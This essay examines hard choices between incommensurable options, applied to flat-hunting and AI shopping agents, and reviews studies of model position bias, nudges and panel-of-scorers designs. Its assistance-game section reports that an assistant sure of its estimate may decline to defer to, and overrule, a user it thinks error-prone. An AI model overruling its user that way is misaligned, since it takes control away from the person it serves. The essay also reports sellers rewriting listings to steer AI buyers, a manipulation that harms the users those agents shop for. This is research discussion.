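Suppose a decoy leads the woman to take flat A when she would otherwise have picked B. The letting agent has steered her to one of two acceptable flats, but he hasn't made her worse off by her own standards, since A isn't worse than B. In the decoy pump he steers her twice, and she ends up with A when she could have kept A+, which is better at every weight she considers reasonable.

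She may still object to steering that leaves her no worse off. The letting agent may earn a higher commission on A, and she might not want him to profit from her indecision. A money-pump argument can't support this objection, which is about who should control her choices and who should profit from them.

Steering can also leave her worse off without any trades. Suppose she goes to her office and a gym every working day. A decoy leads her to pay £30 a month more for a flat ten minutes closer to the office. Later, another decoy leads her to choose a gym that is £20 a month cheaper but ten minutes further away. Either choice may be reasonable, because she has no settled view of what ten minutes are worth. But with the cheaper flat and the nearer gym, she would have spent just as long travelling and paid £10 a month less.

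Remembering what she turned down won't protect her here if she only compares flats with flats and gyms with gyms. She would have to compare whole arrangements, which soon becomes impractical. So a person who makes many small choices has reason to be wary of decoys, even though each one seems harmless. The simplest precaution is to ask what she would choose if the dominated option weren't there. If she would have to pick, she can do so without letting the seller decide for her.

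### Committing to a weight

Commitment deals with the flat and the gym more directly. If the woman decides what ten minutes are worth to her and keeps to it, she won't pay £30 to save them in one place and refuse to pay £20 in another. If she also settles on a weight of 0.6 for cheapness, A+ scores 6.92 against 6.2 for B, and she refuses the first swap in the money pump. Decoys no longer affect her either, because they don't change the scores of the other flats. A settled policy would have the same effect, so she doesn't need to accept Chang's view that the will creates reasons.

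The protection lasts only as long as the commitment. If she can commit to location on Monday and to cheapness on Tuesday, the letting agent can sell her B on Monday and A on Tuesday. She also loses some flexibility, because she will turn down flats she would once have considered just as reasonable. The protection is worth that small loss when she faces many similar choices. For a choice she will make only once, a commitment protects her no better than a coin toss would, though she may have other reasons to commit.

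People's tendency to talk themselves into a preference may protect them in much the same way. If the woman swaps A+ for B and then comes to like B more, she is less likely to accept A. But the corrected free-choice experiments found only a modest effect and did not offer people a series of trades, so relying on this tendency against a determined seller would be unwise.

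## How do current AI agents choose between options that are hard to rank?

Suppose the woman leaves the choice of flat to an AI agent, a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that let it act for her. If she has told it only that she cares about price and location, it has no better grounds for ranking flats A and B than she does. It could tell her so, pick one of the two, or choose whatever the letting website promotes.

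In experiments, models have seldom reported the problem. They tend to apply a simple rule that ranks almost any pair of options, and when the rule doesn't decide, small things such as an option's place on the page can have a large effect. Researchers know much more about how models choose than about why, because few experiments can distinguish indifference from a gap in a model's preferences. (A model's "preferences" here are just the pattern in its choices.)

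### Do models recognise a missing preference?

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B about the preferences of imaginary people. Some of the questions had no answer.

In the bundle task, a model saw how someone ranked a list of single items and had to work out which of two bundles that person preferred. Suppose someone ranks four dishes in the order pizza, sushi, burgers, tiramisu. If her liking for each dish doesn't depend on what comes with it, she must prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and tiramisu, because she prefers pizza to sushi and burgers to tiramisu. But if the bundles are pizza and tiramisu or sushi and burgers, the correct answer is that nobody can tell from her ranking which she prefers, because the first bundle contains her favourite and least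 favourite dishes and the ranking doesn't show how much more she likes one dish than another.

The models were almost always right when the ranking determined the answer, but they nearly always named a bundle even when it didn't. With complete rankings of 50 items, GPT-5.2 declined to choose in 17 per cent of the cases the ranking left undetermined, and the other three models never declined. Results were similar for rankings with ties or missing items, even though the instructions there allowed the answer "can't decide".

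Each model chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item in at least 80 per cent of the unanswerable cases. This rule is called "lexicographic" because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then, if the first letters match, by the second. All four models followed it even when comparing one high-ranked item with a bundle of more than 20 lower-ranked ones.

A lexicographic rule produces a ranking however hard the choice is. If price came first, flat A would beat flat B by being just a pound a month cheaper, however bad its location. That may be an acceptable rule of thumb for some users, but they can correct it only if they know about it, and it appeared as a stated assumption in at most 17 per cent of the models' answers. Letting the models write code did not help, because their programs used the same rule and got all of the unanswerable bundle questions wrong.

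The bundle task tests whether a model can recognise that it lacks information about someone's preferences. It doesn't show that anyone's preferences have a gap, because the person in the example may have a firm preference between the two meals that her ranking of single dishes doesn't reveal. For a user the result is much the same either way, since the model acts on a ranking she never gave it. Hosseini and Khanna also worked on an earlier study about who should receive a kidney, which Hosseini and colleagues cite as evidence that models don't reproduce the indecision people express about hard moral choices.

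### Does an explicit way out help?

A model might name a bundle only because the question seems to require one. Hosseini and colleagues therefore tried a multiple-choice version that included the answer "not enough information". In the bundle task, three of the four models still ignored it. GPT-OSS 120B answered 37 per cent of the unanswerable questions correctly, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 100 to 83 per cent.

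A general warning that preferences may not determine the answer had a stronger effect. GPT-5.2 identified 80 per cent of the unanswerable cases, up from none, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 43 per cent. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer more often, whether or not there was an answer.

Worked examples did better in one case. After seeing some, GPT-OSS 120B was right on 83 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 97 per cent of the answerable ones, so there was little trade-off between the two. But models learned only narrow lessons from examples. On questions about an item missing from someone's ranking, examples of missing items raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0 to 97 per cent, while examples about bundles left it at 0. A designer would therefore have to foresee each way in which a user's preferences might not settle a choice.

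Another task came closer to the formal definition of incomplete preferences. A model received a list of statements that a person preferred one item to another, and had to say which of two items she preferred. Her preference follows by transitivity if a chain of statements links the two items; otherwise the pair is unranked. The table shows how often the models were right with 100 items and 150 statements, where the linked pairs were nine steps apart.

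| Model | Unranked pairs, open question | Unranked pairs, "not enough information" listed | Linked pairs, open question | Linked pairs, "not enough information" listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

With the open question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually invented a ranking for unranked pairs, for example by counting how many other items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B appear to do well on these pairs, but they often stopped searching too early and also declared linked pairs unranked. Listing the extra answer eliminated Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give that answer far too often. A test that used only unranked pairs would then have given all four models a perfect score.

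### Taking whatever comes first

Most experiments on models' own choices don't let them decline. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or saving a child from a terminal illness, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders. Larger models were more decisive and more consistent. For the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

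When a model had no clear favourite, it often gave the same letter whichever order the two options were listed in. GPT-4o tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. In one example, GPT-4o chose whichever came first when offered a car or $3,000. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" in both orders as a strategy for expressing indifference when a model has to choose. Their main evidence is that a statistical model of each AI's preferences made better predictions when they averaged the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. But an even split would also fit better than treating the answers as real preferences if GPT-4o had a gap between the car and $3,000 rather than being indifferent.

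The small-improvement test could help here. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car, whichever is listed first. If it doesn't rank the car and $3,000 at all, even as equals, it may keep choosing whichever option is labeled A. The jump to $10,000 is too large to distinguish between these cases.

Even that test could mislead, because a model may favour a position for reasons unrelated to its preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In 170 of the questions, the two investments were identical, so an unbiased model would choose each letter half the time. GPT-4o put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one letter, and Claude Sonnet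 4.6 put practically all of it on one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42.

Buchanan and Foster treat position as a bonus that the model adds to an option's score. Suppose an AI agent weights price and location equally, scores flats A and B at 6.5 each, and adds 0.3 to whichever comes first. With the small discount, flat A becomes A+ and scores 6.6. B still wins by 6.8 to 6.6 when it comes first, and A+ wins by 6.9 to 6.5 when it comes first. The agent therefore takes the first flat both before and after the discount. An agent with a gap in its ranking might do the same, but this one has a complete ranking and a bias toward the first option.

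The two economists remove the bonus by averaging over both orders, but this can't reveal gaps either. It leaves one number for each pair, which must be positive, negative or zero, so the method always yields a preference or a tie. They also report a "completeness" score, which is close to perfect for most models, but it measures only how reliably a model answers with one of the letters on offer. A model that could not rank two investments would still score 100 per cent if it always replied "A".

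Nielsen and Rigotti let people answer "exactly the same" or "I don't know", but neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Buchanan and Foster let models do so. Allowing these answers would be a better test than forcing a choice, although a model's "I don't know" might reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself rather than how it would act.

### Missing a small improvement

A product's position on the page also affects whether models choose it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked models to choose something suitable for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

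Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. The published estimates imply that if all eight products were the same, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37 per cent of the time and the bottom-right one 4 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often choose the second product in the top row, at 27 per cent. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference, and the bias persisted when the models received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

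The same shop shows why the small-improvement test needs Messerli and Reuter's control question, whether the improved option is better than the original. Allouah and colleagues in effect tested this by showing models otherwise identical products, one of which had a customer rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the better product 72 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 29 per cent and GPT-4.1 about 15 per cent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never failed. Because GPT-4o usually ignores an extra 0.1 even when the products are otherwise identical, we could not infer that it had a gap if it ignored the same difference between two very different watches.

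These were plain mistakes, since one product was better and no values conflicted. They were rarer in newer models and when prices or ratings differed more.

### Adding an option that nobody should want

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether a useless third option changes how models compare the other two. They added an investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either original, then measured how much the odds of choosing one original over the other changed. On their scale, 1 means the odds stayed the same and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.30 and Google's open model Gemma 4 0.12. The best score was 0.92, for Llama 3.1 8B.

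How much this inconsistency affects a model's choices depends on the starting odds. If a model prefers one investment by 1,000 to 1, multiplying or dividing those odds by three changes almost none of its choices. If the odds start even, the same change moves the probability of choosing that investment to 75 or 25 per cent. Buchanan and Foster note that the instability therefore shows up only near indifference, which is also where we would expect to find any gaps.

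The scores also partly reflect how strongly a model responds to anything. Llama 3.1 8B's choices depended only weakly on return and risk, while Gemma 4's depended on them almost 40 times as strongly. A model that barely responds to good reasons will tend to respond little to bad ones too, so Llama's high score doesn't mean it chooses more rationally.

Both of the other investments dominated the added one, so it gave neither an advantage and was not a decoy in the strict sense. Kremena Valkanova and Pencho Yordanov tested real decoys in 2024 by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play recruiters choosing between job candidates. They found an attraction effect in both models, which persisted even when the researchers warned the models about it. Both models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. A new test would provide better evidence about gaps if one candidate were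 clearly better than the decoy and the other were hard to rank against it, as Gerasimou's rule requires.

### Defaults and labels

A website can influence an AI agent's choice without adding any products, for example by preselecting one or labelling it a best seller. Behavioural scientists use the term "nudges" for features that steer a choice without removing any options.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave LLM agents a game that psychologists had already used with people. A player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of prizes worth different numbers of points. The contents are hidden, and the player loses two points for each number they uncover. In some rounds, the game offers the basket with the most prizes in total as a default, which the player can accept or decline.

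People earned about 161 points without the default and 175 with it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned the same estimated 179.54 points with the default, which suggests that they accepted it every time. This worked well in this game because the default was usually a good choice. Without the default, GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 points, fewer than the 150 it would have earned by choosing at random, because it spent so many points on uncovering numbers.

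*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, confirms the general result with leading models. Weak cues that slightly shifted people's choices shifted the models' choices more, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse. Some recent reasoning models were no more sensitive than people, but only inconsistently, and they used a lot of compute.

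Shopping is closer to a choice between incommensurable options than the game is, because the game has a right answer. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 17 models each had two product pages open in a browser and had to put the better product in the basket. Some pages carried one of ten messages, such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers used pairs of products as they found them, then pairs with the same rating, and finally those same pairs with equal prices too. The table shows how many percentage points the messages added, on average, to a product's chance of being chosen.

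| Chooser | Original products | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

For most models, the messages mattered more as the other differences disappeared. Price followed a similar pattern, with Llama 4 Maverick favouring the cheaper product by 30 points when ratings differed and by 93 points when they were equal. Small differences in price or rating were often enough to decide the choice, and much larger ones had little additional effect. Cherep and colleagues infer that the models follow a hierarchy of simple rules, going by ratings first and then by price. Price had some effect even when ratings differed, so the hierarchy is not strict, but it resembles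 the best-item-first rule in the bundle task.

Some of these responses are sensible. When two products have the same price and rating, a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter is a fair reason to choose one of them, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is an actual benefit. These two messages had the largest effects. The order in which the agent viewed the products is harder to defend as a reason. With equal ratings and prices, seeing a product first made Gemini 2.5 Pro 47 points less likely to choose it and GPT-4.1 Nano 93 points more likely.

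Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the original products. Viewing order, ratings, price and messages moved their choices by between 4 and 10 points, and only the effect of the messages was statistically significant. Effects in models reached 90 points or more, but this contrast overstates how stable each person's choices are. If some shoppers look for a bargain and others distrust cheap goods, their responses to price cancel out in the average, even if they all care a great deal about price. Repeated runs of one model are more like repeated choices by one shopper with one set of tastes. There is also no human figure for products with equal ratings and prices, where people too might rely more on a label.

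Telling a model about the user greatly changed its choices. If the instructions said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the messages had almost no effect. If they said the user valued these recommendations highly, the model nearly always chose the product with the message and largely ignored price and ratings. This helps users who can say what they want. But if a person cares about both price and quality and mentions only one, the agent may neglect the other.

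More reasoning doesn't reliably protect an agent from nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), selecting a product in advance raised its share of choices from about 50 per cent to 92 per cent when agents did no extended reasoning, and to 86 per cent when they did a lot. But more reasoning made agents more susceptible to messages about what other people had chosen.

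### When context changes the choice

Websites also set a mood, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) studied how mood affects the choices of 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models read a short description of a situation, then chose between a standard and a premium version of an everyday product, such as jam. Some descriptions suggested pleasure, such as buying a reasonable treat after a small reward, while others suggested practicality, such as replacing something that had run out.

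On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a description that suggested pleasure. Bigger models and models that reasoned before choosing were not reliably less sensitive to the description. The effect was largest where the choice was most ambiguous and shrank as models became more certain.

As with decoys, that pattern could come from gaps in preferences or from complete but noisy preferences. Suppose a cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing the premium jam. If that amount raises a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent, it would raise a 95 per cent chance only to 98 per cent.

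Some shifts are reasonable. A user who says she is buying a treat has revealed something about how much weight she gives to quality, and a good assistant would respond to that. Whether she paid with a gift card or from her bank account had the least bearing on what she wanted, because she kept any unspent money either way. This cue had the smallest effect, but it still raised premium choices by 36 per cent.

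Sun and colleagues were testing a theory that people choose more premium products when they shop for pleasure because they tend to care less about price and more about quality. The models also chose more premium products, but only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both of these changes. This is a reason not to infer from human-like choices that a model has human-like gaps.

### Who decides for the buyer?

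If an AI agent has no settled way to choose between two products, sellers have an incentive to influence its choice. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, using data on competitors' sales. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on which model acted as the buyer.

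Even without any seller's influence, a model's habits in settling close choices can direct all the shoppers who use it to the same few products, whereas shoppers who each pick on a whim spread their purchases across the acceptable ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some brands of stapler got no sales.

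A single update can also change these habits. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top, and market shares shifted substantially. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to its successors, and developers have already replaced most of the models in these experiments.

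## Can an AI agent be built to recognise incommensurable options?

An AI agent can tell the woman that it can't rank flats A and B only if its design allows for that answer. The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that most designs don't. In what Wang calls the Identification Problem, agents built to optimise can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones, or from options where one is clearly better. The argument is strongest for systems with explicit scores, such as self-driving cars.

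### Why the usual methods miss gaps

When an agent has several objectives, engineers usually combine them into one score, a method called scalarisation. A self-driving car's planner, for example, adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then chooses the path with the best total. Engineers choose the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement.

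One total can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. With a single weight of 0.5 on cheapness, the agent would therefore give flats A and B the same total and choose A+ over B because of its small discount, as an indifferent person would.

Having the agent treat any difference below 0.2 as too close to call would not fix this. A+ would no longer beat B, but it would no longer beat A either, although it is the same flat as A at a lower rent. Such a margin of error fits people who can't tell similar options apart, but not people whose values compete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes the same distinction.

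Engineers can also compute the Pareto front, which contains every option that no other available option dominates, but two options on it need not be incommensurable. Flats A and B are both on the front. They would both stay there if A scored a perfect 10 for cheapness, even though A would then score higher overall at every weight the woman accepts. Wang gives the more drastic example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Two options on the front can also be equally good. A shopper may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, and neither bundle dominates the other.

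Engineers mostly use Pareto methods to discard dominated options, so Wang doesn't blame the methods for leaving the final choice open. In one of Wang's examples, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, identified the dominated ones and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Wang objects that no later step separates the hard choices from the easy ones and the ties.

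A third possibility is to measure entropy, which is how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the options. A 50–50 split has higher entropy than a 90–10 split. But an even split could mean a gap, a tie or a lack of information. The split can also depend on settings unrelated to values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested nine leading models as agents in simulated dilemmas. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points.

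### A panel of scorers

Wang proposes a design for an AI agent based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's model of several permissible rankings. The agent would have several scorers, each with slightly different weights. If the scorers disagreed about how to rank two options, the agent would report that it can't rank them. Wang has not tested the design, but the example of the flats shows how it would work.

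| Weight on cheapness | A against B | A+ against B | A with cheapness 10 against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | B wins, 6.8 to 6.2 | B wins, 6.8 to 6.28 | A wins, 7.0 to 6.8 |
| 0.5 | Tie at 6.5 | A+ wins, 6.6 to 6.5 | A wins, 7.5 to 6.5 |
| 0.6 | A wins, 6.8 to 6.2 | A+ wins, 6.92 to 6.2 | A wins, 8.0 to 6.2 |
| Agent's verdict | Can't rank them | Can't rank them | Prefers A |

Since the agent also prefers A+ to A, the small-improvement test shows a gap between A and B and not a tie.

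The unanimity rule is essential. Engineers normally combine several models by voting or averaging, but a majority vote would produce a tie between A and B, with one scorer on each side, and then favour A+ over B by two to one, so the agent would again look indifferent between A and B.

Scalarisation and the Pareto front are the two extremes of this method. If the designer permits only one weight, the agent ranks every option. If the designer permits every weight from 0 to 1, one flat beats another only if it is better in both respects, which is essentially the Pareto test. A panel lets the designer choose something in between.

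With three or more flats, the designer also has to decide which ones to shortlist. Suppose flat C scores 6.4 for both cheapness and location, so its overall score is 6.4 at every weight. Benavoli and colleagues describe one rule that would keep C, because neither A nor B beats it at all three weights, and another that would drop it, because it isn't the best at any of them. There is a good case for dropping it, because another flat will be better whichever weight the woman settles on.

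### Who decides which weights count?

The range of permitted weights determines how often the agent says it can't rank two options. The table shows how cheap flat A has to be before the agent prefers it to B, and how many pairs of flats the agent would leave unranked if their scores were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 10.

| Permitted weights on cheapness | Cheapness score A needs to beat B | Pairs left unranked |
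|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | Above 8 | 0% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Above 8.67 | 7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Above 9.5 | 13% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Not possible | 24% |
| 0 to 1 | Not possible | 50% |

A company that wants its agent to run without interruption therefore has a motive to set a narrow range, which hides choices that its customers would find hard. A very wide range makes the agent nearly useless. The tenant should obviously set the range when the agent is choosing a flat, but many people have a stake in the range used for hiring or organ allocation. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies Chang's idea to such groups and treats hard choices in AI system design as matters for stakeholders to deliberate.

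The range of weights has sharper limits than anything in the woman's mind. When flat A scores 9.5 for cheapness, the agent can't rank it against B, but at 9.51 it prefers A. Small errors in setting the limits do little harm. Suppose she would also accept a weight of 0.39 on cheapness, but the agent's range stops at 0.4. If A scores 9.6 for cheapness, the agent takes it. At 0.39, the weight least favourable to A, A scores 6.794 and B scores 6.83, so she loses only 0.036 points.

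A more serious problem is that a panel's output doesn't show why its scorers disagree. Wang intends each set of weights to be one that a person could reasonably hold, with none of them uniquely correct. But if a designer doesn't know the user's weights and builds three scorers from guesses, the agent will report the same split, even though asking the user could resolve it. If each scorer represents a different person, the split shows disagreement between those people, even if none of them has a gap. The panel therefore detects gaps only if the designer has already worked out what the different sets of weights represent.

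Wang expects a panel to be slower and to need more computation than a single scorer. For flats with known scores, the extra computation is trivial because each scorer does one line of arithmetic. With two objectives, the agent needs to check only the lowest and highest weights, since a flat that scores highest at both also scores highest at every weight in between. The extra computation becomes substantial when each scorer is a separately trained neural network.

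### What forced choices hide

A designer could learn the range from people's choices instead of guessing it, but the usual data don't record when people can't rank two options. To train a language model, developers often show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a "reward model", which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Benavoli and colleagues object that people usually have to choose one of the two answers, even when they can't rank them.

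Suppose the woman has to choose between flats many times. Each time she goes by whichever weight is on her mind, with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 equally likely, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. She will take A over B half the time and A+ over B two-thirds of the time. The standard statistical model for such data, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each option a utility u and assumes that

P(she chooses x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

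The model will give A and B the same utility and A+ a utility about 0.69 higher. It therefore represents her gap between A and B as a tie, and her gap between A+ and B as a mild preference for A+. It also predicts that she will choose A+ over A only two-thirds of the time, when she always will.

Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if someone with two competing utilities draws a new weight for each choice, she looks like a person with one utility who makes random mistakes, and makes them more often when the options conflict. Repeated choices therefore contain traces of gaps in her preferences, but the standard model misses them because it assumes the same amount of noise for every pair of options. Even a better model couldn't distinguish those gaps from noise in complete preferences.

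These apparent mistakes could make an agent less willing to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues study an "assistance game", in which an AI assistant tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from her choices. The assistant can act, do nothing or defer to her, and if it defers, she can let it act or switch it off. If she makes no mistakes, the assistant loses nothing by deferring. If it believes she makes mistakes and treats its estimate of her utility as certain, it does better not to defer. Designers who force her to rank options she can't rank could therefore lead such an assistant to overrule her even though she is rational.

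In their model, letting her leave options unranked solves this problem because, if she is rational, no other action dominates deferring. But an assistant with several utilities may be unable to rank deferring against acting, so deferring isn't necessarily best. The forced choices also do less damage if the assistant tracks how uncertain its estimate is, since it may then defer even to someone who seems to make mistakes.

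Pooling many people's choices can cause a different error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that some reward models trained on pooled comparisons can fail to favour an answer that every annotator prefers, though it does not show that such cases are common. A panel with one accurate scorer for each annotator would never make this error, because it favours an answer whenever all its scorers do.

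### Letting people say they can't rank

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) come close to a working version of Wang's proposal in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. They note that developers commonly discard comparisons in which people don't state a preference. In their method, a person can answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal or the two are incomparable, and the agent learns from all four answers.

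With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's advantage in each. The model calculates

preference score = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

conflict score = γ × |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β.

A high preference score makes "the first is better" more likely, and a very negative one makes "the second is better" more likely. A high conflict score makes "incomparable" more likely. γ measures how sensitive the person is to conflict, and β measures her general tendency to call options incomparable. Another constant accounts for ties. The table shows the scores for the flats when β is 0 and γ is about 0.14.

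| Comparison with B | Advantage in cheapness | Advantage in location | Preference score | Conflict score | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.6 | Incomparable |
| A+ | 3.2 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.62 | Incomparable |
| A with cheapness 10 | 5 | −3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A is better |

These verdicts match the panel's because, ties aside, this γ makes "incomparable" the most likely answer for exactly those pairs whose ranking differs between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A larger γ corresponds to a wider range of weights. The model therefore works as a probabilistic version of Wang's panel, with the advantage that the agent can learn the range from the person's answers.

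The work is mostly theoretical, with an illustration in a simple grid world. Drago and colleagues also prove that in any model of this kind, "incomparable" answers can create several local best fits, so training may stop at one that isn't the best overall. If there are two objectives, the answers reveal what the person cares about, though not which objective is which, but if there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers.

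Benavoli and colleagues used software called PrefGP to learn from the choices of a simulated person with two hidden utilities. She rejected an option only if another beat it on both. For example, she chose an option with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 over one with 7.25 and 1.79, but kept both options when the alternative had 9.1 and 8.88. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the software recovered both utilities, apart from differences in scale that would not affect her choices.

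The hidden utilities can differ from the objectives. For the woman choosing a flat, they could be the scores at weights of 0.4 and 0.6. If flat A has a cheapness of 10, it scores higher than B at both weights, so learning the utilities from her choices avoids Wang's objection to the ordinary Pareto front.

Wang doubts that developers could collect such answers on a large scale, because people would need careful conceptual training to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty. Experiments give some reason for optimism. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects seemed to distinguish gaps in their preferences from indifference without such training, though they were worse at distinguishing gaps from a lack of facts. A developer could at least check that annotators have the facts, and follow up some answers by slightly improving one option and asking again.

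### Do language models choose at all?

Wang acknowledges that the argument about optimisers doesn't directly apply to language models. In Wang's view, a language model asked to decide between Lisbon and Barcelona isn't really making a choice, because it has no desire for seafood or good weather and produces its verdict by predicting what text should come next. It can advise a person or play the part of a decision-maker. Wang thinks this also applies to models that take actions, because they work the same way.

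This standard for choosing is too strict. A human travel agent won't eat the seafood either, but she makes a choice when a client lets her book whichever city she thinks best. A self-driving car's planner has no desire for a comfortable ride, yet Wang counts it as a decision-maker. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, researcher Adel Bibi says companies already use AI agents to make bank transactions and book travel. Once an agent has paid for the flight to Lisbon, it has chosen the destination for the user, however it arrived at the decision.

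As Wang points out, a language model has no explicit list of weights, so the argument about scalarisation doesn't show that it can't recognise a gap. Wang accepts that advanced models can say that a choice is hard and explain why, but the experiments on unanswerable questions found that they often fail to do so when they should. Hosseini and colleagues also found that models chose "none of the above" too rarely when none of the solutions offered was valid. Better training might reduce these weaknesses, and they don't prove that the task is impossible.

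Wang replies that no study has shown a language model identifying options as incommensurable. One candidate, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl and colleagues, 2025), by Wang's account defines discretion as necessary when principles conflict, which is the Pareto test again. A principle favouring cheap flats conflicts with one favouring good locations even when A scores 10 for cheapness and the woman would find the choice easy. Checking for such conflicts could still serve as a first filter, since nobody needs to make a trade-off when all the principles agree.

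A designer could also have the language model read the listings and score each flat on price and location, then use a few lines of ordinary code to apply the panel's rule. The verdict would depend on the accuracy of the model's scores, but the user could see and change the weights.

### The Parity Model

Chang proposes a rival design, based on the view that hard choices are cases of parity. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that parity limits what AI can decide, because machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything to a single number. Chang would instead change the design so that a system can report that two options are on a par, as well as that one is better than, worse than or equal to the other.

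Chang also objects to how designers now handle trade-offs. According to *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, one common method is to replace the values with a proxy, such as how closely a candidate's CV resembles those of successful employees. Another is to adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. Chang argues that both leave out hard choices.

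*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes two applications. The first is a hiring system that flags candidates who are on a par and hands the choice to the hiring committee. The members clarify which values matter most, and their answer changes how the system treats later candidates. The second is a language-model app that identifies whether a user's decision is a hard choice, explains the values at stake and asks what she is willing to commit to. Chang leads the project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the logician Kit Fine is on the team. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it can show at most that the idea works on a small scale.

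One of Wang's criticisms of Chang's approach is that Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI it covers or offer a constructive proposal. This was a reasonable complaint about Chang's earlier work, but the Oxford project addresses part of it by naming two systems.

Wang also asks why machines need to recognise hard choices when people have long relied on software that can't. Chang gives one answer in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), where she compares AI with well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be acceptable, but a child who always went along with them would become the person her parents wanted. Wang gives three more answers. If no single set of weights is correct, designers can't align an agent with human values by choosing one. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's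 student if he had left his mother without hesitation. Finally, agents now make a wider range of decisions than older software did, with less supervision.

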